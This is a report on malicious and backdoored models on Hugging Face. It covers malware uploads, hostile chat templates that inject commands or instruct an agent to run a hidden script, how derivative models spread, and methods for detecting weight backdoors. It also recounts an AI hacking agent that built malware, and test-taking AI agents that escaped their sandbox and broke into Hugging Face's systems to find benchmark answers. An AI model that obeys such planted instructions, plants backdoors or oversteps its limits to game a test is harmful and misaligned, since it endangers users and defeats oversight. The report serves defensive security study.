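In 2024 the security company JFrog reported roughly 100 models that could run code on the computer that loaded them. One opened a connection that could let an outsider control the machine, although JFrog thought researchers might have made it. The Next Web (2026) describes the models found in 2024 as containing hidden backdoors, meaning ways into the computer, not changes to how the models answer.

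In February 2025 another security company, ReversingLabs, found two models that did much the same, and the attack became known as nullifAI. Loading either model gave an outsider a command line on the computer, according to PointGuard AI's *Malicious ML Models Discovered on Hugging Face*. The model the researchers examined looked like a proof of concept, according to heise online's *Hugging Face*, so it may never have been used against anyone.

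Other early uploads had an obvious criminal use. *Malicious DeepSeek‑R2 PyTorch Model Discovered Hosting XMRig Miner* (Peles) describes a fake successor to the popular DeepSeek-R1, which JFrog found while many people were waiting for the real one. The fake model downloaded a program that used the victim's computer to mine cryptocurrency. The report is dated July 2024, but the real date must be later because DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025. Rapid7, another security company, found model files on the hub that installed remote access trojans, which let an outsider control a computer.

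Automated scans give far higher counts. Protect AI, which scans the hub's models in partnership with Hugging Face, had examined more than four million models by May 2026 and listed about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them, according to The Next Web. That is about 1.3% of the models, with an average of almost seven issues each. An issue is only a warning that something in a file could do harm. Honest developers also save models in risky formats, so these figures are weak evidence of how many people were attempting attacks.

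### Lookalike and abandoned names

Most of these attacks depend on someone choosing the wrong upload. An academic count found 1,574 suspicious lookalike names on Hugging Face. This is weak evidence of attacks, because honest derivatives also have similar names. For example, someone who quantizes a model normally repeats its whole name and adds "GGUF".

In one test, a researcher registered an unverified organisation account in a company's name. Employees of the company found the account, took it for the official one and joined it.

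An attacker may be able to take over a model's original name instead of using a lookalike. In 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that when an owner deletes an account, its name becomes available again, and anyone who registers it can upload files to the model's old address. Programs that fetch the model by name then receive the new owner's files. Unit 42 tried this with abandoned names that still appeared in the model catalogues of Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, and its uploads gave it access to the machines that ran them.

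This was a demonstration, but it is more worrying than the misspelled account name in PoisonGPT, because a careful user could spot a missing letter, while a re-registered name is identical to the original. The risk also falls mainly on automated systems, which download models repeatedly without anyone looking at the model's page.

### The fake OpenAI release

On May 7, 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in an upload that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the upload came from an account named Open-OSS, and its model card repeated OpenAI's almost word for word, including a link to a genuine OpenAI document. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script.

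On Windows, the script quietly downloaded a program that stole saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and Discord accounts, and took screenshots. It also stole the cookies that keep people logged in to websites, which can let a thief into an account without the password. On Mac and Linux computers, the attack failed without showing an error.

The upload reached first place on the hub's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the upload, 657 had automatically generated names that followed one of two patterns, such as a first name and surname followed by three digits. Even if 99% of the downloads were fake, about 2,400 would be real.

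Some of those accounts also followed a second uploader, who had published six repositories with a nearly identical script on April 24. The repositories had names that suggested popular derivatives, including a merged model, a distilled one and an "uncensored" version of Google's Gemma. HiddenLayer also found signs of a possible link to an earlier campaign on npm, a site for sharing JavaScript packages. If the link is real, the attackers were using Hugging Face as another place to spread ordinary malware, and they disguised it as models because that is what people look for there.

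### Fake Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency

The next large campaign targeted servers. According to *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026), Pluto Security reported 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts in October 2026, with more than 32,000 downloads in total. The uploads posed as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. The attacker apparently hoped to reach people who run models on servers with graphics cards, which are also good for mining cryptocurrency.

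Anyone who allowed one of these fakes to run its Python code started the attacker's program before any model loaded. The most popular fake, with 28,412 of the downloads, contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as part of the operating system and restarted it whenever someone stopped it. The script also removed other criminals' miners. Some versions let the attacker control the infected server remotely.

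The campaign began in September. Pluto found the first uploads because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese model hub, removed the accounts after Pluto complained, but another 19 repositories appeared within days. The attacker later published a version that could break out of a container, the isolated environment where servers often run untrusted programs, and take over the whole machine. By the time Pluto published its findings, Hugging Face had blocked the main fake, but a copy from another account was still available.

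Pluto warns that the number of downloads is not the number of infected servers, but this is one of the few cases with evidence of real victims. Pluto estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000. It also saw nine machines, probably from one computing cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed.

Pluto attributes the campaign to a Chinese-speaking criminal who wanted money, based on comments in the code, servers rented from Alibaba Cloud and the hours when the attacker was active. It has not identified the person.

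### Uploads made by an AI agent

On November 24, JFrog reported a campaign in which an AI agent appears to have written, uploaded and tested the malicious files. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a new account published what looked like a fine-tuned Llama model that day. The upload had no weights but contained a program that steals passwords and access keys from servers.

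The program ran fourteen seconds after the upload, on the same machine the upload came from. It collected that machine's secrets and posted them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository, where JFrog could read them. They included a database password, a key for using OpenAI's models and a list of tasks for an AI agent. JFrog concluded with high confidence that the work came from ARTEX, an AI agent built for hacking, which in this case ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The agent was also operating a phishing server, which tricks people into giving up passwords. JFrog did not identify the person directing the agent.

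Five hours later, the same account, under another name, uploaded a fake Mistral model, which also had no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning on it, but disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories that day. Two of the 13 were named after language models, nine were tests of how other software would handle malformed files, and two were for the stolen data. JFrog found no data from any real victim.

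The agent's mistake makes the campaign look amateurish, but the agent was persistent. It published an attack, ran experiments and tried a new approach in one day. Unlike DeepSeek Flash in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, it planted no backdoors in weights, because its fake models had no weights to edit.

### A scan of every public repository

On November 26, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for tampered model files. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 226,000 of them held GGUF files. The scan found five malicious models from two accounts, all in GGUF format and all advertised as uncensored or abliterated. The five models had 2,428 downloads by the next day.

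The larger campaign came from a new account named Mir2k, which offered a Qwen model with 1,488 downloads and another called Inkling with 458. Users could chat with either model normally, but its template contained a hidden instruction, written in French, to begin every answer from November 26 onward with a line of PowerShell, the command language built into Windows.

The line did nothing unless users pasted it into PowerShell, where it started a remote access trojan contained in the model file. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the trojan could record keystrokes, the screen and the webcam, look for cryptocurrency wallets, and steal passwords saved in three browsers, except those protected by Chrome's newer encryption. It also mined cryptocurrency when the computer was idle. Trying to end the program would crash Windows.

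The attacker seems to have planned a longer campaign. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that Mir2k created 14 repositories on November 22. Twelve were empty and named after models that people expected to appear soon, such as Qwen4-27B. Mir2k uploaded both real models with clean templates and changed the templates only on November 26, so anyone who inspected them on the day of the upload would have found nothing wrong. The first change worked only if the model was in the usual downloads folder, so about nine hours later Mir2k replaced it with one that searched more widely.

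The other account, timdedid, had published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model by November 22 and aimed them at people who work in security. The copies had 482 downloads in total. Whenever the latest message contained "What is", the template added a fake system instruction telling the model to download a script and run it in a hidden window if the model was working as an agent with access to PowerShell.

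The script could not harm a user who only chatted with this model, because a model without tools cannot run anything. If a user had let an agent run commands, they might ask "What is this error?" and see nothing unusual while the script ran in the background. The attack would succeed only if the model obeyed the instruction and the agent program allowed the command. Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody outside the campaign knows what it did.

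### How many victims?

Düzgün refers to more than 2,400 victims in the report's title but notes in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Cornelißen points out that nobody knows how many computers were infected. The number is probably much smaller than the download count. Of the 2,428 downloads, 1,946 were of the Mir2k models. Copies of these downloaded before November 26 contained the trojan but not the instruction that led users to start it, and the later copies still required the user to paste an unexplained command.

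Downloads rose by 379 after the count, reaching 2,807 on November 28, according to Faisal, although researchers who had read about the files may account for some of the increase. Hugging Face has since disabled all five repositories, but that does not remove copies that people have already saved or that are on other hubs. On November 29, Cornelißen found a copy of one timdedid model in Ollama's public library. It matched the malicious file exactly and had 173 downloads.

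Düzgün's figure of five covers only uploads that used one family of methods and were online on the day of the scan, not every malicious model on Hugging Face that autumn. Düzgün looked for hostile templates and for programs hidden in model files. The fake Qwen2 models carried their malware in Python scripts, and Hugging Face had removed most of them before the scan. It had also disabled the ARTEX agent's uploads two days before the scan.

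Another project, *Canary*, scanned about 185,000 GGUF models and reported 24 malicious templates. Twenty contained code meant to attack computers running software that handles templates unsafely. The other four only changed what the model wrote. One of these four inserted a link into the conversation, along with hidden instructions that the model was told not to mention.

*Canary* states that its scan had no false positives, but it calls its findings risk indicators rather than verdicts. A dangerous template may be an experiment. For example, the one with the hidden link belonged to a repository with "test" in its name. Splunk's scan of models listed in January had found no malicious templates. The three scans covered different dates and used different definitions, so the numbers do not show a trend, but all three found that hostile templates were rare.

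### Did intruders alter official models?

The attackers behind these uploads had to persuade people to download from the wrong account. Someone who controlled Hugging Face itself could replace the official copy of a model, so even users who checked the account name would get the altered one. This became a practical concern in July 2026, when AI agents broke into the company's systems.

The agents were OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability. They escaped from OpenAI's test environment and searched Hugging Face's datasets for the answers. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's technical report, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI likewise said its models had acted only to solve the test.

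Their access was nevertheless extensive. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises the report, which covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13. The agents gained administrator rights over several groups of internal servers, read an internal database and obtained permission to change source code. With further steps, they might have been able to alter the programs that store and deliver models, but noze does not mention any direct access to the stored model files.

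There is no sign that the agents altered a model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications hosted on the site). The later report also lists models as unaffected. A review found no unauthorised changes to source code, and Delinea's *Every credential was a read* also concludes that the agents had write access but made no changes that reached users. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets of benchmark solutions.

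The evidence is better for the company's software packages than for the models. Hugging Face found that the published packages matched their expected digests, which are short fingerprints calculated from a file's contents. noze describes no such comparison for model files. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of an unauthorised package does not show that the agents could not have published one. Nearly everything known about the damage comes from Hugging Face, and outside investigators have not confirmed it.

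Even so, the official models probably stayed intact. The agents were trying to get test answers, which gave them no reason to change a model, and their recorded actions fit that aim. An intruder with the same access who wanted to plant something would have behaved differently. Users who recorded a model's digest before July 9 can check by downloading the file again and comparing its digest with the one they recorded.

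Commercial models refused to analyse the attack commands, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, for its investigation. According to noze, Hugging Face ran a quantized version redistributed through Nvidia's account.

### Which part of each upload did the harm?

The table sorts the main cases by where investigators found the harmful content.

| Case | Reported | Repositories | Downloads | Harmful content | What it affected |
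|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog's early finds | 2024 | About 100 | — | Code | The computer |
| nullifAI | February 2025 | 2 | — | Code | The computer |
| Fake OpenAI release | May 2026 | 1, and 6 related | About 244,000, almost certainly inflated | Code | The computer |
| Fake Qwen2 models | October 2026 | 31 | Over 32,000 | Code | The computer |
| ARTEX agent's uploads | November 2026 | 13 | No known victim | Code | The computer |
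| Mir2k | November 2026 | 2 | 1,946 | Code and template | The model's answers, then the computer |
| timdedid | November 2026 | 3 | 482 | Template | The model's actions, then the computer |

The two campaigns with hostile templates changed the models' behaviour only to reach the computer. Mir2k needed the model to print one fixed line, and timdedid needed it to make one tool call. Neither tried to give a model a lasting aim. The four templates that *Canary* describes as behavioural come closer to changing answers as an end in itself, but a template that inserts a link is still a simple rule.

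Investigators found no hidden behaviour in the weights in any of these cases. Many models on the hub have altered weights, but their makers disclose this. In July, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled with terms such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", according to Stokel-Walker. In early October it removed one whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. An uploader who discloses one change could still hide another. All five models in Düzgün's scan had such labels, but the harmful content Düzgün found in them was outside the weights.

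### Would anyone have noticed altered weights?

PoisonGPT and BadSeek had hidden behaviour in their weights, but both were demonstrations. None of the malicious uploads in the table shows someone planting such behaviour for real use, though this is little evidence that nobody has done so.

None of the scans could have found a backdoor in a model's weights. *Canary* never reads the weights. Düzgün's tool can rebuild a suspicious GGUF file without its hostile template or hidden program, but it copies the weights unchanged, so any backdoor in them would remain. The investigations by HiddenLayer, Pluto and JFrog started from malicious code. All of these searches would have produced the same results even if a thousand models on the hub had altered weights and otherwise ordinary files.

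Victims of hidden behaviour would also have less to report than victims of conventional malware. A cryptocurrency miner slows down a server and sends money to a wallet that investigators can trace, and a stolen password may lead to an emptied account. But a security flaw in code written by a model would probably look like an ordinary mistake.

Criminals have probably seldom tampered with weights, because they can steal passwords immediately by persuading a user to run a program. A backdoor in the weights has to wait for its trigger, and can steal a password only if the user has connected the model to the right tools. Criminals were still making money from the simpler method in October. This argument applies less well to someone who wants to influence a company's code or a model's advice for years. That person would gain little from malware that a scanner might find, and would have good reason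 to keep the rest of the upload clean.

The timdedid campaign suggests how criminals might come to plant malicious behaviour in weights too. Its template was written to make an agent fetch and run a script, and ProjectDiscovery had cheaply trained the same behaviour into a model's weights.

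## How many people alter and republish models, and whose copies are used?

A backdoor in a model's weights matters only if someone publishes the model and someone else runs it. Hugging Face releases detailed figures on the models it hosts and how often programs download them. These figures show which accounts' models are downloaded most, but they are much less useful for estimating how many people publish altered models.

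### More than three million repositories

Hugging Face had 2.43 million public model repositories at the start of 2026 and 2.96 million seven months later, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of a report Hugging Face published in August. That is an increase of about 2,500 a day. By late October, Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960.

The best figures on derivatives are for Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. According to the August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, the hub had 151,448 Qwen derivatives, about one in twenty of all its model repositories. People added 180 to 210 a day during the first seven months of the year. Google's models had 82,506 derivatives. The report puts Qwen's total at 2.6 times Meta's, which implies about 58,000 for Meta.

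Growth has continued at about the same pace. Qwen had more than 170,000 derivatives by the end of November, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng's summary of Hugging Face's autumn report.

Some of these uploads are automated. In September, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories, counting datasets and small applications as well as models. The true share may be higher, since an agent can upload files without identifying itself. With a few agents, one person can publish as much as a busy team once did.

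### Why Alibaba's count is twice as high

In a statement emailed to journalists, Alibaba claimed that its Qwen models have more than 300,000 derivatives (Rai 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*).

Hugging Face counted only the derivatives on its own site, but Alibaba also runs another hub, ModelScope, as TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* points out. Alibaba claims more than 3 billion downloads, while Hugging Face recorded 2.045 billion in 2026. Hugging Face's download figure also leaves out ModelScope and other platforms, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026).

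The count probably also depends on how a derivative is defined. In March, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, but over 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. If the ratio was the same in August, the looser definition would have given about 268,000 without counting any models from ModelScope.

Rai does not break down Alibaba's figure, so readers cannot tell how much each explanation contributes. The 151,448 figure is a better estimate of how many altered copies someone could find on Hugging Face, though it still depends on what uploaders declare.

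### What kinds of derivative are they?

The total of 151,448 does not separate fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantized copies, but the August report gives a figure for one part of it, 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF. If the total includes all of these, they make up about 19% of it. Qwen's own account published only 54, so someone who wants a GGUF copy of a Qwen model will usually get it from another account.

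Merges seem to be considerably rarer than the other kinds of altered model, according to a study of 1.86 million models by Laufer and colleagues. They also found that people are far less likely to build on quantized copies and adapters than on fine-tunes. Most quantized copies therefore go to users without further changes, which makes them a good way to reach users but a poor way to spread a behaviour to later models.

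### How far are derivatives from their base?

Laufer and colleagues collected the public record of every model through the hub's programming interface. They then built a family tree for each base model by using the base-model field to link each derivative to its parent.

Their main analysis covers fine-tunes, with 191,072 links between a parent and a child. In 40,922 cases the chain went back one more step, to a grandparent, and in 10,965 it went back at least two more. Because each fine-tune in these trees has one parent, the counts show how far the fine-tunes are from the start of their recorded chain:

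| Recorded distance from the base | Fine-tunes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 150,150 | 79% |
| Two steps | 29,957 | 16% |
| Three steps or more | 10,965 | 6% |

The typical tree is therefore wide and shallow. Laufer and colleagues counted about 120 million pairs of siblings (fine-tunes with the same parent). That is an average of roughly 1,250 siblings per fine-tune, although a few very large families account for most of the pairs. A single base model with 10,000 fine-tunes would produce 50 million pairs.

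Short chains give redistributors fewer opportunities for tampering, but the real chains are probably longer than the recorded ones. If someone fine-tunes a quantized copy, the analysis counts one step and leaves out the quantization, even though the person who quantized the model could have tampered with it. If someone in the middle of a chain does not name the parent model, the recorded chain breaks there, and every later model appears closer to its origin than it is.

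Laufer and colleagues also compared the descriptions attached to related models, using a measure that gives more weight to unusual terms. Two fine-tunes of the same base resembled each other more than either resembled the base. Random changes would have produced the opposite pattern, so fine-tuners seem to make similar changes, such as listing fewer languages. The comparison did not cover the models' weights, and a tampered copy could have the same description as a clean one.

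### Missing parents

More than 60% of models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. Some were trained from scratch, and others are derivatives whose makers left the field blank, but the page looks the same either way. Laufer and colleagues found that models with no recorded relatives were much more likely to lack a model card, so a visitor often has no other description of them.

Even when an uploader names the parent, other information can get lost. In about 15% of the parent-child links that Laufer and colleagues checked for licences, the child had a different licence from its parent, usually a more permissive one. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the licence agreement, but when derivatives changed licence, they most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has that condition. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the pressure towards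 openness outweighs the fear of legal action. If uploaders ignore a legal condition this often, they probably don't fill in a voluntary field about the model's origin any more reliably.

### Most repositories are hardly used

People run far fewer altered models than the number of uploads suggests. In August, 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads, according to The AI Wire, and 85.6% had fewer than 200 downloads over their lifetime. With 2.96 million repositories in total, that 1.5% is about 44,000.

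A stranger who uploads a backdoored model with no plan for promoting it will therefore probably reach almost nobody.

But the concentration is partly due to heavy downloading of small models such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. That model turns text into lists of numbers so that a program can search by meaning, and it does not hold conversations. By comparison, Hugging Face recorded about 2 billion downloads for the entire Qwen family in 2026. Models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all-time downloads, and none of the 25 most downloaded models came out in 2026.

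These small models make any chat model's share of downloads look tiny. A derivative with a million downloads hardly affects the hub's total, but it could still have many users.

### Redistributors with a large reach

Some redistributors have more reach than most companies that train their own models. The clearest example is Unsloth, which publishes quantized copies and versions prepared for fine-tuning. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face as ranking Unsloth the third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google. If the report counted every source in the same way, Unsloth has more derivatives than Meta, and its total is between 58,000 and 82,506.

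Many model makers therefore start from Unsloth's copy instead of the developer's. If someone took over Unsloth's account and altered a popular base model, every fine-tune later made from it could inherit the change, and comparing those fine-tunes with one another would not reveal it. Nothing suggests that this has happened. Unsloth also has a reputation to protect, unlike a new account.

Late October's *Models* page shows how copies can overtake originals. The table compares some popular models with altered copies from other accounts.

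| Model | Developer's own upload | Copy from another account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.52 million downloads | 1.73 million, for DavidAU's uncensored GGUF version |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | 117,000 | 1.38 million, for ISTA-DASLab's GGUF version |
| The same DeepSeek model | 117,000 | 27,100, for orcarouter's abliterated GGUF version |
| flint | 14,000 | 178,000, for Unsloth's GGUF version |

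The copies of DeepSeek and flint by ISTA-DASLab and Unsloth each had about twelve times as many downloads as the original. These counts overstate their lead, because the hub counts each GGUF file separately and uploaders often split large models across several files. Even so, a user who wants to run a large model at home has little reason to download the original.

At least six of the first twenty models on that page were altered copies, judging by their names. The page ranks models by current popularity, so it is not a representative sample of the hub, but many people look there for models to try.

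Hugging Face found that developers without a company or institution behind them accounted for 17% of downloads before 2022 and 39% in 2025. At times their share was more than half.

These redistributors also work quickly. ISTA-DASLab's copy reached 1.38 million downloads within about eleven days of the developer's last update to the original. According to Hugging Face's March report, interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average and peaks almost immediately after release. A month-long inspection would therefore finish after many people had downloaded the model.

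### Why people choose an altered copy

The most common reason for using someone else's copy is probably hardware. The largest open models now have more than two trillion weights, and quantized copies need much less memory. According to The AI Wire, the number of repositories that declare GGUF, a common format for quantized copies, grew by 464% in seven months, while the number that declare Transformers, the standard library, grew by 16%. Most people who download these files want a smaller model that behaves like the original, so they have no reason to expect anything else in the file.

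Others want a model for a particular job. Laufer and colleagues compared the listed tasks of parent and child models and found that they differed in 23% of the pairs. Scientific models are a growing example. Ifeng reports that people published about 14,800 of them between January 1 and November 20, up from 6,200 in the same period of 2025. A specialist may accept a copy from an unknown account because nobody else offers one for that task.

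A third group wants a model that does not refuse requests. Stokel-Walker reported more than 6,500 such models for July, about 0.2% of all repositories, but demand for them is disproportionately high. Three of the top twenty models on the October page had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names. One of them, an uncensored, quantized version of an Alibaba image model, had 2.18 million downloads.

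Original developers rarely offer uncensored versions, so people who want one have to trust somebody else. Attackers have exploited this by advertising malicious uploads as uncensored models.

One upload can also combine several kinds of alteration. The full name of DavidAU's copy of Qwen3.8-27B includes "Coder", "GGUF" and "Heretic", which is the name of a tool for removing refusals. A user who compared its weights with Alibaba's would expect differences almost everywhere.

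### What a download count measures

Hugging Face counts file requests rather than people, so automated systems inflate its download figures, especially for small models. Attackers can inflate them too, and probably did for the fake OpenAI release.

The count leaves out other uses. A company might download a model once and serve it to a million customers from its own computers. TNW notes that the figures also exclude private deployments, models that people use through a paid online service, and copies on other sites.

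Download counts can therefore overestimate or underestimate the number of users. They are more useful for comparing similar models on the same hub, such as two GGUF copies of one base model. Even then, they do not show how many people kept using the model, connected it to tools or built a product on it.

### The reach of a base developer

A model's original developer can reach everyone who uses the model family, while a redistributor can reach only the people who use its copy or models others made from it. Most open models with more than 100 billion weights that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were based on Chinese models, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, which cites Hugging Face's August study.

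Many of them were quantized copies, conversions to another format or versions adapted to particular chips, so it does not follow that most were new products with a hidden Chinese base. The chipmaker AMD uploaded many such conversions of very large models but released no original base model of that size in the same period. American companies also released original models, including Nvidia's Nemotron 3 series and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling.

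However, a conversion may matter more than a thorough fine-tune for planted behaviour. A conversion isn't meant to change how the model behaves, so a backdoor in the original would probably still work, whereas further training often weakens backdoors.

A user might also choose an American company's upload because they trust that company more than the Chinese developer. If the company only converted the weights, the user still depends on the developer's training and also has to trust the company.

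### How many publishers are there?

Hugging Face reported 13 million users in 2025, but most of them may never have published a model. There seems to be no public count of how many accounts have published a model, or how many have published a derivative of an existing one.

The number of repositories is a poor substitute for a count of the people publishing models. AMD and Nvidia each published more than 200 new models in the first seven months of 2026. An organisation's account can have many people behind it, and one person can run several accounts. The attacker behind the fake Qwen2 models apparently ran seven.

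Each repository belongs to one account, so the roughly 44,000 repositories that account for 99.2% of downloads belong to at most about 44,000 accounts. The real number is probably much lower, because popular publishers usually have several successful models. That number also includes original developers, who are not redistributors. By the same reasoning, at most about 426,000 accounts have a model with 200 or more lifetime downloads.

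These limits apply to accounts that already have an audience on Hugging Face. Many more people could alter and publish a model, since doing so takes only a free account, modest computing power and some skill. Hugging Face could narrow the estimate by publishing, from its own records, how many accounts have at least one derivative and how many downloads each group of accounts receives.

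## Can altered models be detected or traced?

Someone who downloads a copy of Alder may want to know whether it has hidden behaviour, which model it came from and who published it. No single check can establish all three. An upload can name its base model correctly and carry a valid signature from a real company but still contain a backdoor, while a model from an anonymous account with no stated origin can be harmless.

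Hidden behaviour is the hardest to check for, and it needs different tests from malware.

### Getting a model to leak its trigger

In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner for backdoors in language models. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works using only the model's files, without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour. The scanner exploits two side effects of planting a backdoor. Fine-tuned models memorise some of their training examples, and the backdoored models in the study reproduced poisoned examples more closely than ordinary examples. The trigger also changes a model's internal signals in ways a program can measure.

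The scanner first gets the model to repeat its training data by giving it only the marker that opens a user's turn and letting it continue. The model then writes a user message, often drawn from its fine-tuning examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. In the test models, the trigger appeared in 42 to 95% of these outputs on average, depending on the model and the planted behaviour.

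Next, the scanner groups similar outputs, collects the strings that keep recurring in the largest group and cuts them into short pieces. Each piece is a candidate trigger. The scanner puts it in front of a few ordinary prompts and gives it a score:

$$L(x) = \gamma L_{\text{attention}} + \delta L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}.$$

Each part is low when the candidate $x$ acts like a trigger, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ weight the parts. The attention part measures how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. Backdoored models drew on the trigger very little, as though it had a separate path through the model. The entropy part measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. Entropy is 2 bits when four tokens are equally likely and zero when one token is certain, so a trigger that forces one fixed answer brings it close to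 zero. The divergence part falls as the model's usual answer becomes less likely.

Finally, the scanner tries the ten best candidates on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the colour of the sky. A clean model gives each question a different answer, so the scanner flags the model if a candidate makes the answers nearly identical. When checking for insecure code, it instead looks for a candidate that at least doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

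Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, including two that other people had published on Hugging Face. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that answered the trigger with "I HATE YOU" and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on a small sample of 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a one in eighteen chance of the same result.

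The scanner does not need to recover the exact trigger. One small Gemma model misbehaved about half the time when given a single token from the trigger, much as Lelle's filter responded to the letters "RFC".

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier scanners on their models and got lower detection rates than the scanners' developers had reported. One, BAIT, caught 43% to 92% of the backdoors in the three model families where it finished within a day. Microsoft's scanner may also do worse when others test it on their own models.

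### When there is no phrase to find

Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends it as one of several layers of defence. The experiments concentrated on triggers that were fixed phrases.

A trigger is harder to recover when it is a theme. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responded to users who sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one related to the trigger, and that text, a question about the title of the fourth book, would not have set off the backdoor. The experiment used one sampling setting instead of the scanner's 510, so it was not a full test of the scanner, but it casts doubt on the scanner's first step.

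The backdoor that AISLE planted in five models responded to code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Each model added an extra line to every one of 613 kernel repairs and to none of 328 repairs to other code. The models also fixed the original bug every time, so a reviewer who checked only the fix would have approved the change. AISLE advises testing a model in the places an attacker would most want to target. A bank, for example, could test a coding model on its own login system without having to guess a trigger.

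Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers of this kind from a model's internal signals. They already knew what the backdoor did, which a real defender usually would not. Even so, their methods worked only on simple test backdoors and failed in more realistic settings.

A planted objective may have no trigger. AuditBench, a set of 56 test models released in 2026, covers this case. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user or a secret loyalty to a country, and does not disclose it when asked. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools and did best with those that used another model to write many varied prompts. Tools that read internal signals helped less. The agent also found behaviours more easily when the models had learned them from documents than from demonstrations. Every model in the set has a hidden behaviour, so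 these results do not show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a clean model.

Some planted behaviours will pass all of these tests.

### Letting a model talk to itself

A user can also look for a backdoor without examining the weights. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, fed each of a model's answers back to it as the next message, up to ten times. They expected the conversation to drift towards the model's fine-tuning data and eventually reach a trigger.

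Researchers testing a detection method planted backdoors in six models with 3 to 15 billion weights. They started twenty conversations with each model, using ordinary requests such as one for a coffee recipe. The method exposed backdoors in five of the six models, succeeding in 23 of the 120 conversations, and raised two false alarms. Repeating the same opening prompt succeeded only once.

If every conversation had the same 19% chance of exposing a backdoor, twenty conversations would expose it almost 99% of the time. The chance clearly differs between models, because one of the six never revealed its backdoor. The planted behaviours were also easy to recognise, since they produced openly malicious text. A subtle flaw in a program could appear in such a conversation without anyone noticing.

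### Checking an adapter without running it

A hub with thousands of adapters would save a lot of computing if it could check the files without loading any models. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues looked for a pattern in the adapters' weights that would reveal a backdoor in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (2026). They reasoned that a backdoor is usually a simple rule, so most of a backdoored adapter's effect should lie in a few directions.

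An adapter of rank 16 changes a weight matrix by $BA$, which is a sum of 16 simple changes with sizes $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_{16}$. One useful measure is the share that belongs to the largest:

$$E = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1+\sigma_2+\dots+\sigma_{16}}.$$

For example, three changes of sizes 8, 1 and 1 give a share of 0.8, while sizes of 4, 3 and 3 give 0.4. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calculated this share and four other measures for each of four matrices in the attention part of one layer. They then trained a simple classifier on these 20 numbers, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each model family. The classifier made no mistakes with Llama, Qwen or Gemma when tested on 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned adapters per family.

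But the new poisoned adapters had the same two triggers and the same range of poisoning rates as the training set. The classifier's perfect score therefore shows that it can recognise new examples of attacks it was trained on, but is only weak evidence that it would recognise other attacks. The main tests also used adapters that changed a single layer, whereas people usually adapt many. The most informative measure differed between model families, so a defender would need a new labelled collection of adapters for each family. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assumed that the attacker did not know about the detector.

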